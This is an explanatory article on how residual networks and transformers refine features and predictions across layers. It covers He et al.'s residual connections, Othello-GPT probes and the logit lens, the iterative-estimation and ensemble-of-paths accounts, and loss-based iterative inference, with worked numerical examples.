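# How residual networks refine features and predictions layer by layer

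## Residual networks, Othello-GPT, and two ways to read a layer

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector of activations (a list of numbers) and computes another vector from it. In a residual network, each block of layers computes a change to its input vector, and the network adds that change to the input. The transformers behind today's language models are residual networks, and so are many image classifiers.

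Because every block adds to one running total, the total partway through the network has the same form as the total at the end. Researchers can therefore study both in the same way, by asking which input features they can recover from the vector and which output it would give. One account of the results, called iterative refinement or iterative inference, is that successive layers improve an estimate of the same features or the same prediction. In an older account, each layer builds new features out of the previous layer's, such as shapes out of edges and objects out of shapes. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, where researchers can check an estimate against the true board.

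### Adding to a vector instead of replacing it

In a plain network, layer i computes h(i+1) = G(h(i)), where G is usually a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The new vector replaces the old one, so if a later layer needs something from h(i), G has to copy it into h(i+1).

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, proposed the residual connection as the cure for a training problem. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, their plain network with 18 layers had an error of 27.94%, and their plain network with 34 layers did worse, at 28.54%. The deeper network also had the higher error on its own training images, so overfitting could not be the reason. This is odd, because the deeper network can in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass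 their input through unchanged. Training did not find that solution. The authors suspected that a stack of nonlinear layers has trouble learning to do nothing, so they let each block compute only the difference between the desired output and the input:

h(i+1) = h(i) + F(h(i))

A residual block can pass its input through unchanged by driving its weights to zero. Without adding any parameters, skip connections lowered the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for an 18-layer residual network.

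Applying the equation repeatedly gives the property on which everything later depends:

h(L) = h(0) + F(h(0)) + F(h(1)) + … + F(h(L−1))

Each block has its own weights, so F is a different function in each. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived this form and contrasted it with a plain network, where, ignoring nonlinearities, the last vector is a long product of matrices applied to the input. Each block takes the running total as its input, so changing an early term of the sum also changes the later ones.

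The formula is exact only if nothing acts on the total. The 2015 design applied a ReLU after every addition, and the 2016 design moved it inside the block. A few blocks in an image classifier also change the size of the vector, so the sum has to start again there. The 2016 paper also tested other ways of carrying the input forward. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a 110-layer network had an error of 6.61% with the unchanged shortcut and 12.22% with a shortcut that passed through a learned linear map (a 1×1 convolution). The learned map could have settled on the identity, so He and colleagues attributed the higher error to difficulty in training rather than a lack of expressive power. The field adopted the unchanged shortcut because it trains well, and it also happens to make the inside of a network easier to read.

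### Why a shared sum makes layers comparable

In a plain network, reordering the numbers in the vector at layer 3, and the neighbouring weights to match, leaves the outputs exactly the same. The seventh number at layer 3 therefore has no built-in relation to the seventh number at layer 4. In a residual network, the outputs stay the same only if the vector is reordered in the same way at every layer, because each layer adds the seventh number of F(h(i)) to the seventh number of h(i).

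Transformers have an especially clean version of this structure. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, and keeps one vector for each position in the sequence. Every layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from the vectors at some positions to the vectors at others. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both add their output to the total:

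m(i) = h(i) + Att(h(i))

h(i+1) = m(i) + MLP(m(i))

Att is the summed output of all the heads. (This leaves out a rescaling step before each sublayer.) In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at a position the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each sublayer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output through another. A layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

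At the end of the network a last linear map, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into one score per possible output. These scores are the logits. Write U for the unembedding and leave aside a final rescaling. Since U is linear, it distributes over the sum:

logits = U h(0) + U F(h(0)) + … + U F(h(L−1))

Each block therefore adds its own term to the score of every output. Applying U to the partial sum after any block also gives a score for every output.

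The architecture does not guarantee that those scores mean anything. Suppose a block's output equaled Rh − h, for some rotation R. The stream would then go from h to Rh, keeping all its information but changing every direction. The residual equation allows this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) uses the term "representational drift" for a milder form of the problem, in which features have different codes at different layers. Layers that add to the same sum can share a code, but researchers have to check how far they do in each network.

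### Othello and its legal moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move is legal only if it encloses a straight row of opposing discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips every enclosed disc. A player with no legal move forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither side can move. The player with more discs wins.

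The federation's sample game shows how much a short list of moves leaves out. Letters mark the columns and numbers mark the rows, counted from the top. White starts on D4 and E5, and Black on E4 and D5. Black can open at C4, D3, E6 or F5, and chooses C4. This encloses the white disc on D4 between C4 and E4, so D4 turns black. White can answer at C3, E3 or C5, and chooses C3, which encloses D4 along the diagonal to E5 and turns it white again.

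The game so far is "C4, C3". Square D4 has changed colour twice but does not appear in that record. Black can now play D3 only because D4 is white and D5, just below it, is black. Black's other legal moves are C2, E6 and F5. To get from a list of moves to the legal continuations, one apparently has to work out the board along the way, or find some shortcut that gives the same result.

### Othello-GPT

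In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built a network that has to do this task. Othello-GPT is a GPT-style transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The four centre squares are filled at the start, so they need no tokens. The input is a list of moves, and the training target at each position is the next move. The training data contain no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. Each token starts as a random vector, so even the fact that C4 is next to C3 isn't given.

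Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. Only the second matters here. Nobody in the synthetic games was trying to win, so the network learned which moves are legal but not which are good. (AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, by contrast, has the rules built in and trains to win.) If the players in the training games choose evenly among their legal moves, the best possible prediction after "C4, C3" assigns a probability of one quarter to each of C2, D3, E6 and F5, and zero to every other move.

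On games held out from training, the synthetic version's top guess was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing particular games does not explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that began with one particular opening of the four, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%. However, the measure is lenient because it checks only whether the most probable move is legal, so a network could pass and still miss half of the other legal moves.

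At a given position, all eight layers of Othello-GPT process the same moment of the same game, not successive turns. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a transformer that replayed the game one move per layer would need 60 layers, because the longest game has 60 moves. If the board recovered at layer 2 differs from the board recovered at layer 6, the difference comes from the network's computation, since no disc has moved.

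### A probe for the board, the unembedding for the move

Nanda and colleagues read the layers of Li and colleagues' synthetic version in two ways. Both methods end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A linear probe recovers the board. It is a small classifier, separate from the network, that takes the 512 numbers at one layer and computes

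p = softmax(W h(i))

for each of the 64 squares, with three scores per square. The researchers know the true board from the rules of the game, and they adjust W until the probe's answers match it as well as they can, while the weights of Othello-GPT stay fixed. The three labels are MINE, YOURS and EMPTY, relative to the player to move. After "C4, C3" it is Black's turn, so C4, E4 and D5 count as MINE, C3, D4 and E5 as YOURS, and the other 58 squares as EMPTY. Why these labels suit a linear probe better than black and white do is a matter for the probe results themselves.

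Othello-GPT's unembedding maps 512 numbers to 60 logits, which give the predicted move. The model normally applies this map once, after the last layer. Nanda and colleagues applied it to earlier layers too and looked at which moves had the highest logits, a technique known as the logit lens.

The two methods have different weaknesses. Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for each layer, so each probe can adapt to whatever code that layer uses. If the probes get more accurate from layer to layer, the board is easier to recover from the later layers, but the rise in accuracy alone does not show that the layers share a code. A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. The unembedding is one fixed map and part of the network's own computation, so if it produces sensible moves from an early layer, that is evidence that the layer already uses the same code as the output.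 If it produces nonsense, the result is harder to interpret, since the layer may hold the information in another form.

One figure in the paper by Nanda and colleagues compares the two readings layer by layer. The top row shows the board that the probe recovers at each layer, and the bottom row shows the legal moves that the unembedding predicts from the same layer. Under iterative refinement, we would expect the top row to look like a single board whose errors disappear from left to right, and the bottom row like a single list of moves that loses its illegal entries. Nanda and colleagues present the figure as an illustration of this process, and the evidence of how general the pattern is comes from the averages over many games that they report alongside it. Even if both rows improve together, this does not show that the network derives the moves from the board.

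### Better estimates or new features

The question about layers takes one form for features and another for predictions. For features, it can be put in terms of a single direction. Let d be the direction in the residual stream along which a probe finds "D4 is MINE", so that the dot product h(i)·d measures how strongly layer i supports that statement. The residual equation gives

h(i+1)·d = h(i)·d + F(h(i))·d

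If blocks refine features, the last term is often nonzero and tends to push the total towards the truth about D4. If blocks compute new features, the last term stays near zero once earlier blocks have computed the state of D4, and the block's output lies along other directions that previously represented nothing, such as one for "D3 is a legal move". A 512-dimensional stream has room for both kinds of update, and both satisfy the equation, so only measurements on trained networks can tell them apart. The answer may differ between layers of the same network.

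For predictions, the question is whether each layer improves on earlier layers' prediction of the next move, or whether the early layers do preparatory work and the prediction appears late. An answer about predictions does not carry over to features, or vice versa. Suppose one layer computes the colours of D4 and D5, and the next layer uses them to raise the score of D3. Read through the unembedding, this looks like a prediction gradually improving, even though the second layer has computed a new feature.

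## Layers as repeated estimates or as many short paths

Two groups working on image classifiers tried to explain why a residual network still works after researchers remove one of its blocks, whereas removing a layer ruins a plain network. Both gave up the assumption that every layer computes more abstract features than the one before. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes that several blocks in a row estimate the same features, each improving on the last estimate. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) treats a residual network as a collection of many paths, most of which skip about half of the blocks.

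### Estimating the same features

The few blocks that change the size of the vector divide a residual image classifier into stages. Greff and colleagues suggest that the level of abstraction changes only between stages. The first block of a stage roughly estimates that stage's features, and the later blocks refine the estimate. If the first block detects simple shapes, the later blocks in the stage work on simple shapes too. The network still has a hierarchy from edges to objects, but each level may take many layers.

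To state this exactly, let a(k) be the value of one feature after block k of a stage, and let A be the value that the estimates converge to. Both depend on the input image. The assumption is that the error averages out to zero over all images:

E[a(k) − A] = 0

An estimate can therefore be far off for a particular image, as long as the errors average out to about zero across images.

The residual formula follows in a few steps. The assumption holds for block k−1 as well as block k, and subtracting one equation from the other removes A:

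E[a(k) − a(k−1)] = 0

In a residual block, the new value is the old value plus a change, a(k) = a(k−1) + F, so the equation becomes E[F] = 0. The block therefore keeps the average error at zero if its changes average zero over the data. Batch normalization, a common layer that recentres and rescales activations across a batch of images, pushes a network towards this condition.

Greff and colleagues derive a second architecture by supposing that a block computes a complete new estimate H instead of a change. The network then has two estimates of A, the old one and H, and has to combine them. The two weights must add up to 1, or the combination would be wrong on average. If the errors of the two estimates are uncorrelated, the combination with the smallest error variance is

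a(k) = (1 − T) a(k−1) + T H, where T = Var(a(k−1) − A) / [Var(a(k−1) − A) + Var(H − A)]

For example, if the old estimate has an error variance of 1 and the new one has 4, the new estimate's weight T is 0.2 and the combined variance is 0.8, lower than either. (If the errors are correlated, the formula uses each variance minus their covariance.) Highway networks, which Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber introduced a few months before residual networks appeared, combine the old and new estimates with the same equation. The variances are unknown in a highway network, so a learned layer called a gate computes T from the input.

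The assumption is weaker than the idea it is meant to express, because a block can satisfy it while changing what a feature means. Suppose a feature equals 1 for the half of the images that contain a circle and 0 for the rest, and a block replaces it with a feature that equals 1 for the half that contain a face. The change averages zero across the images, but the feature now represents faces instead of circles. The derivation also isn't specific to residual networks, since any new value can be written as the old value plus a change. Errors that shrink on individual images would be better evidence for refinement.

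### Measuring the estimates

Greff and colleagues looked for both properties in a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, using 5,000 validation images. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero after every block. The standard deviation of the error also fell from block to block within each stage. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the early estimates were too low on average.

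The falling standard deviation is less informative than it looks. Since A is unknown, the error must be measured against a substitute, and the natural choice is the output of the stage's last block. That error would shrink even if every block added an unrelated random number, because fewer additions remain after each block. The assumption also defines A only as the value the feature ends up at, which need not be useful for classifying the image. A later account instead defines improvement by the network's loss.

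Visualizations by Chu, Yang and Tadinada, which Greff and colleagues reproduce, give more direct evidence. They follow one filter through the three blocks of a stage. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated the filter most were three light sources and six specular highlights (bright reflections on shiny surfaces). In later blocks, eight of the nine were specular highlights. The filter became more selective while still responding to the same kind of feature, as refinement predicts, although this evidence covers only one filter.

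On ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 7.17% of images, compared with 7.53% for a highway network with about as many parameters. Without batch normalization, both networks fitted the training data better, but their error rates on new images rose to 9.40% and 10.03%. Greff and colleagues concluded that batch normalization helps by preventing overfitting, and that its tendency to push changes towards a mean of zero does not easily explain the benefit.

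In a language model trained on the Penn Treebank, the difference was much larger. Greff and colleagues replaced the model's two highway layers with other types and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. Two highway layers gave 79.13, four residual layers 91.32, and plain layers 92.60. A version that gated only the old value and always added the new one in full reached 79.15. The task apparently required discarding some features depending on others, such as the type of word. The layers that worked best could easily replace a feature, so the idea that layers preserve features does not fully extend to this task.

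### Unravelling a network into paths

Veit and colleagues started from the residual equation instead of an assumption about estimates. Take three blocks, F1, F2 and F3, and substitute each equation into the next:

h(1) = h(0) + F1(h(0))

h(2) = h(0) + F1(h(0)) + F2(h(0) + F1(h(0)))

h(3) = h(2) + F3(h(2))

At each block, a signal can go through F or skip it, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes from h(0) to h(3):

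- no block: the input itself
- one block: F1, F2 or F3
- two blocks: F1 then F2, F1 then F3, or F2 then F3
- three blocks: F1, F2, then F3

A residual network of n blocks has 2^n paths through its layers, while a plain network has only one.

The 110-layer network that Veit and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 54 blocks of two layers each, plus a first and a last layer. The number of paths that go through exactly k blocks is the binomial coefficient C(54, k), so the average path goes through 27 blocks. More than 95% of the paths go through between 19 and 35 blocks.

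The paths that matter most for training are shorter still. Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the error responds to small changes and is computed backwards from the network's output. Veit and colleagues sampled individual paths and found that the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They then multiplied the gradient for each path length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient comes from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

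They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch of images, so that the average path had 11.5 blocks. Its test error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant. Long paths are therefore unnecessary for training this network. But the experiment does not show that the blocks work separately, because the 23 active blocks still ran one after another, and each took an input that the previous ones had changed.

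### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from trained residual networks, without retraining, by removing F and keeping the skip connection, so that h(i+1) = h(i). In a plain 15-layer VGG-type network used for comparison, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance, an error of about 90% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In the 110-layer residual network, most single deletions made no noticeable difference, but removing a block that shrinks the image between stages did modest damage. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly, though removing those blocks did somewhat more damage. The damage from these removals fits the proposal by Greff and colleagues that the features change level between stages.

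The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks. Each deletion halves the number of paths, so about one path in a thousand remains after ten deletions. The error at that point was around 20%, and performance dropped severely after 20 deletions. They describe the loss up to ten deletions as slight, although 20% is about three times the error of the intact network. They say the network tolerates these losses because deletions mostly destroy long paths. By their formula, ten deletions leave 34% of the paths that go through 5 blocks, 1.5% of those that go through 17, and 0.04% of those that go through 27.

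Veit and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks whose inputs and outputs had the same size. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. They compared this behaviour to that of an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Removing one model from an ensemble does little harm. On this view, the paths of a residual network do not depend strongly on each other, even though they are trained together.

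The contrast with VGG is weaker evidence for the many-paths view than it first appears. The layers of a plain network need not share a representation, so when one layer is removed, the next receives its input in the wrong representation and fails, whether or not the network had many paths. A residual network survives the removal if its blocks share a representation, which refinement also requires.

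### Why deletion cannot decide

Both accounts predict that removing one block does little harm. Greff and colleagues' explanation is that the next block receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features and can still refine it, while Veit and colleagues' is that half of the paths remain. The accounts differ on whether a later block relies on earlier blocks having improved the estimate. Refinement implies that it does, since the right correction depends on the remaining error, whereas an ensemble implies that it doesn't, since each member contributes the same thing whatever the others do.

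A small example shows why the final error can't distinguish the two views. Suppose a feature should reach 16, and four blocks add 8, 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 15. In one network, each block adds half of the remaining gap. Without the third block, the gap before the fourth is still 4, so the fourth adds 2 and the total is 14. In another network, each block adds a fixed amount, so the total without the third is 13. Both totals are still close to 16, but the fourth block's output doubles in the first network and stays the same in the second. Reordering the blocks doesn't change the total in either network.

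Telling the accounts apart would require measuring the later blocks' outputs after a deletion to see whether those blocks make up for the missing correction. Veit and colleagues measured classification error instead. Later experiments that delete layers from language models have the same problem. Even the older view that every layer computes new features is consistent with a harmless deletion, if the missing block's features matter for few images or if other blocks compute similar ones.

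Both accounts can also be partly right. Greff and colleagues object that the ensemble view does not explain how a block can still function when its input lacks the contributions of other blocks. They propose that the blocks in a stage work on the same features, which would explain why so many of the paths are usable.

Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tried to support the ensemble view by building shallower networks with several residual functions side by side in each block. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.37% for the better of two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of parameters (1.7 million). An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block had an error of 7.37%. Parallel functions can therefore replace most of the depth on this task, but some sequence of steps still helps. These results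 show what a shallow network can learn, but the 110-layer network may reach the same accuracy in a different way.

### Paths that do not add up

The eight paths correspond to eight terms of a sum only if the blocks are linear. If F3 is linear, F3(u + v) = F3(u) + F3(v), so its output splits into one part for each path that leads to it. With a ReLU, this equality can fail. For u = 3 and v = −2, ReLU(u + v) = 1, while ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) = 3. When F3 is nonlinear, its output depends on its whole input at once, and there is no unique way to divide it among the paths.

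Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that the sum over all 2^n paths is exact for linear blocks. For nonlinear blocks, they expand the network with a generalized form of Taylor series, which leaves a remainder that need not vanish however many terms are included. The gradient still splits into 2^n terms, because the chain rule turns the derivative of the network into a product of factors (1 + Fi′). This is why Veit and colleagues could measure gradients path by path. However, each derivative in those terms depends on the activations of the complete network, so even the gradient paths are not separate networks.

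In October 2025 Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, gave an explicit expansion for blocks whose outputs are multiplied by a constant λ:

h(n) = h(0) + λ Σ Fi(h(0)) + λ² Σ Fj′(h(0)) Fi(h(0)) + …

The second sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. In the λ term, every block acts independently on the original input, like a member of an ensemble. In the λ² term, Fj′ measures how block j responds to a small change in its input, here the change that block i made. A path through two blocks is therefore a linear approximation of how the later block responds to the earlier one, rather than the composition Fj(Fi(h(0))) that the unravelled picture suggests.

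Dherin and Munn present their theorem as a proof of the ensemble view, with depth as the size of the ensemble. The formula supports this most clearly when λ is small, but a standard residual network has λ = 1. The higher terms describe the dependence between blocks, which is treated as minor in the ensemble view. Dherin and Munn's experiments suggest these terms are useful. On CIFAR-10, a network with 100 blocks and no batch normalization did not train with λ = 1. It reached 87.53% accuracy with λ = 1/100 and 89.02% with λ = 1/10, as high as the standard network with batch normalization. They think the smaller value may suppress the higher terms too much.

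Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, measured how badly simple addition fails in trained networks. They took an ImageNet classifier with 8 blocks, switched off every subset of them in turn, and recorded the output of all 256 versions. The average of these outputs gave the same top class as the full network for only 0.6% of images. In a classifier with 16 blocks and 65,536 versions, the figure was 2.5%.

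They then calculated terms that do add up to the full output. For two blocks, the joint term is the output with both blocks on, minus the two outputs with only one on, plus the output with both off. It measures the pair's effect beyond the two blocks' separate effects. Terms for larger groups are calculated the same way. Measured by squared size, the terms were concentrated in groups of about 5 blocks in the smaller network and 10 in the larger one. In the smaller network, groups of up to three blocks accounted for only 14% of the total.

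Yan and colleagues conclude that having short paths does not make the blocks' contributions simple. But part of the pattern comes from their method, because the term for a group of k blocks combines 2^k outputs with alternating signs, so irregular differences between the outputs accumulate in the large groups. If all the outputs were independent random numbers, the average group size would be about 5.3 and 10.7 in the two networks, close to the measured 5.0 and 9.9. In a simpler test that avoids this problem, they multiplied every block's output by 0.8. This changed the predicted class for 27% of images in the smaller network, so its blocks are not small corrections that can be treated separately. Each block probably also does more in that network, which has 8 blocks compared with 54 in the network of Veit and colleagues.

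### Small steps and averaging together

Other recent theory drops the idea that a network must either refine an estimate or average over many contributions. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, studied residual networks with L blocks, each containing M units such as neurons, whose outputs shrink as L and M grow. As L increases, the network approaches a smooth process in which the vector changes continuously. After a fixed number of training steps, the distance from this limit is at most of the order of

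1/L + 1/√(LM)

The 1/L term comes from taking finite steps along a smooth curve, and the other term comes from the blocks' independent random initial weights. Neighbouring blocks are like noisy samples of the same update, so their noise partly cancels. Making the network four times as deep divides the first term by four and the second by two. In this limit the blocks average out noise as an ensemble does, but every update still depends on the vector that the earlier blocks produced.

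In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements that could separate the two effects. They trained small residual networks with 6 to 48 blocks to imitate a fixed network with 128. In one experiment, all the blocks of the fixed network had the same weights, so its vector followed a smooth curve that a shallower network could copy in larger steps. After enough training, the part of the loss that depends on depth L fell as 1/L³. In the other experiment, the blocks had independent random weights, and the vector moved more like a random walk. This part of the loss then fell only as 1/L, and successive updates in the trained networks were nearly at right angles.

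Liu and colleagues explain the 1/L result by averaging. Each block approximates the whole transformation with its own error and contributes 1/L of the result. If the errors are independent, their average shrinks as 1/√L. The loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of the loss shrinks as 1/L. Doubling the depth halves it, whereas in the smooth case doubling the depth reduces it to an eighth. The rate alone is not a reliable test, because the smooth case also showed a rate close to 1/L early in training, before the blocks had learned their steps accurately. Liu and colleagues therefore also compare the directions of successive updates, including in language models. There they find a pattern closer to averaging.

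## Residual blocks as small steps that lower the loss

Greff and colleagues judged a block's estimate by its distance from a final value that nobody can observe directly. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, instead used the network's loss, the number that training reduces. They define a block as performing iterative inference if its output moves the vector in a direction that lowers the loss. Researchers can check this on a single image by taking the dot product of the block's output and the gradient of the loss.

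### Splitting the loss between blocks

For a training image with a known label, let L(h) be the loss from applying the network's final classifier directly to the vector h, and let n be the number of blocks. L(h(n)) is then the network's ordinary loss. For an earlier vector h(j), L(h(j)) is the loss the network would have if it skipped its remaining blocks. Computing this loss is the image-classifier version of the logit lens.

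If a block's output F is small, the loss after the block is approximately the loss before it plus a linear correction:

L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∂L/∂h

The gradient ∂L/∂h has one number for each entry of h, the rate at which the loss changes with that entry. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, and the terms it leaves out are of the order of F squared. For the last block it gives

L(h(n)) ≈ L(h(n−1)) + F(h(n−1)) · ∂L/∂h(n−1)

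The first term on the right is the loss one block earlier, so the same approximation applies to it. Repeating this back to block i gives

L(h(n)) ≈ L(h(i)) + Σ F(h(j)) · ∂L/∂h(j), with j running from i to n−1

The final loss is therefore an early loss plus one product per block. A product is negative if the block's output makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that lowering the final loss during training encourages each block to change its input in a direction that lowers the loss. They compare this to gradient descent, which ordinarily changes a network's weights over many training steps. Here the weights stay fixed, and the vector for one image changes from block to block.

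The derivation works only if L(h(j)) means the loss from applying the classifier directly to h(j), as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* makes explicit when restating it. If L(h(j)) meant the loss after running all the remaining blocks, it would be the same for every j, and there would be no change in loss to split among the blocks. The gradient in the formula also differs from the one backpropagation computes during training, which passes back through the remaining blocks to h(j).

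### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes and the vector has two entries. The classifier computes the score w·h with w = (1, 0), and the loss for an image of the first class is

L = log(1 + exp(−w·h))

At h = (0, 0) the score is 0, the two classes are equally likely, and the loss is log 2 = 0.693. The gradient is (−0.5, 0), so raising the first entry lowers the loss and changing the second entry does not change it.

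Let the block's output be F = (0.4, 0.3). Its dot product with the gradient is −0.2. Both vectors have length 0.5, so the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2/0.25 = −0.8. The first-order approximation of the loss after the step is 0.693 − 0.2 = 0.493. The true loss at the new vector is log(1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.513, so the approximation is accurate to within about 0.02.

If the output is ten times larger, F = (4, 3), the cosine is still −0.8, but the predicted loss is 0.693 − 2 = −1.307. This loss cannot be negative, and its true value is 0.018. The direction is right in both cases, but the formula gives a usable number only for the small step.

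The prediction was too low both times because this loss is convex: its graph curves upward, so a straight-line approximation never lies above it. The same holds for any linear classifier with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Any block that lowers such a loss must therefore have a negative product with the gradient, and measuring the sign adds little to the plain observation that the loss fell. (The classifier in Jastrzębski and colleagues' networks also contains a ReLU, so for them this guarantee does not hold exactly.)

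A negative inner product between the loss gradient and a block's update guarantees a lower loss only if the update is small enough. Suppose the model gives three classes equal probability, and a block then lowers the score of one wrong class by 3 and raises the score of the other by 2. The inner product is −1/3, but the loss rises from 1.10 to 2.13.

### Why the loss can rise along the way

The derivation has an exact counterpart that needs no approximation:

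L(h(n)) = L(h(i)) + Σ [L(h(j+1)) − L(h(j))]

This holds for any sequence of vectors, including those of a plain network. Training lowers the total on the left but does not constrain the individual differences, so some of them can be positive. In the two-class example, suppose the first block adds (−0.5, 1) to (0, 0), which raises the loss from 0.693 to 0.974. If the second block then adds (3.5, 0), the loss falls to 0.049. The 1 that the first block adds to the second coordinate has no effect on the classifier, but the second block may depend on that 1 to compute its update. A network that lowers the loss in two equal steps can end with the same loss, so training does not favor it.

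Wang, Wei and Li (2026), in *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks*, make this objection more generally. Standard training supervises only the final output, so the error at intermediate layers may rise, stay level or fall. They also prove that a residual network can always be built so that its error never increases with depth. However, a block can meet this condition by outputting zero, so the proof doesn't show that every block lowers the error.

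Their experiments are more informative. They trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them like tokens, on ImageNet. One version trained in the usual way and another trained on the sum of the losses at every layer. They then applied each network's final classifier to its intermediate layers. For the 24-layer networks, the share of images classified correctly was:

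| Layer | Trained on the final loss | Trained on the loss at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10% | 42.42% |
| 8 | 0.13% | 74.79% |
| 16 | 0.19% | 80.51% |
| 20 | 12.29% | 80.60% |
| 22 | 49.38% | 79.90% |
| 24 | 76.70% | 79.76% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so chance accuracy is 0.1%. The network with standard training stays close to chance for two thirds of its depth. Its loss falls from 7.01 at layer 2 to 1.30 at layer 24, and 88% of that fall happens in the last four layers. The 12-layer networks reach similar final accuracies, 78.42% with standard training and 78.29% with a loss at every layer. At layer 6, however, their accuracies are 0.35% and 66.79%. The same architecture can therefore reach nearly the same accuracy with or without gradual improvement across layers. The early layers of the standard networks may still hold useful information in another form.

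A second difficulty is that the gradient depends on the correct label, which is not part of a block's input. If the image in the two-class example belonged to the other class, the gradient at (0, 0) would be (0.5, 0), and the output (0.4, 0.3) would raise the loss from 0.693 to 0.913. A block can therefore lower the loss only by pushing towards the class that its input already suggests, and only on images where that class is correct. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) separates two requirements for a new block inserted into a network. Some movement of the hidden vectors must lower the average loss over all inputs, and the block must be able to produce that movement, at least to first order, when its output is close to zero.

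### The direction of the blocks' outputs

The argument does not show what individual blocks do, so the evidence for iterative inference comes from measurements. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four residual networks on CIFAR-10 and repeated the main tests on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes.

| Network | Blocks | What comes between stages | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
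| ResNet-110 | 54 | Learned convolutions | 1.7 million |
| Single-representation | 10 | Nothing (one stage) | 1.8 million |
| Average-pooling | 30 | Averages over 2×2 squares | 12.2 million |
| Wide ResNet | 12 | Learned convolutions | 45.7 million |

Jastrzębski and colleagues designed the single-representation and average-pooling networks for this analysis. Their only learned layers outside the blocks are one initial convolution and the classifier, so nearly all the learned processing happens in the blocks.

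Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient of the loss at that block's input. The average cosine was negative for every block in all four networks, and more strongly negative in the later blocks, especially in the two deepest networks. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

In the earlier stages, this measurement differs from the quantity in the derivation because the vectors are the wrong size for the final classifier, so the gradient has to pass back through the later blocks. A negative cosine then means that a small move in the block's direction would lower the final loss after the later blocks have run. This can be true even if the early vector would give a useless prediction on its own. For the last stage, Jastrzębski and colleagues also attached the classifier directly after each block, as the derivation requires, and the cosine was negative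 there too and stayed so throughout training.

The cosines are small. For the last block of ResNet-110, the value was around −0.1, an angle of about 96 degrees. Two random vectors of the same size (4,096 numbers) typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so the alignment is well beyond chance. But only 1% of the output's squared length lies along the gradient, which is much less direct than the phrase "gradient descent" suggests. The other 99% may be preparation for later blocks, new features, or movement that has no effect.

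The pattern also appears outside image classifiers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports the same test on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. Only 5% of pairs of random vectors with the same number of entries (8.4 million) had a cosine below −0.0006.

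### Large early changes, small later ones

A block could have a negative cosine and still replace most of the representation, so Jastrzębski and colleagues also compared the length of each block's output with the length of its input. In the single-representation and average-pooling networks, the first few blocks made large changes. The ratio was highest in the first block, whose output was up to twice as long as its input, and then fell steadily with depth. The early changes were much smaller in ResNet-110 and the wide network.

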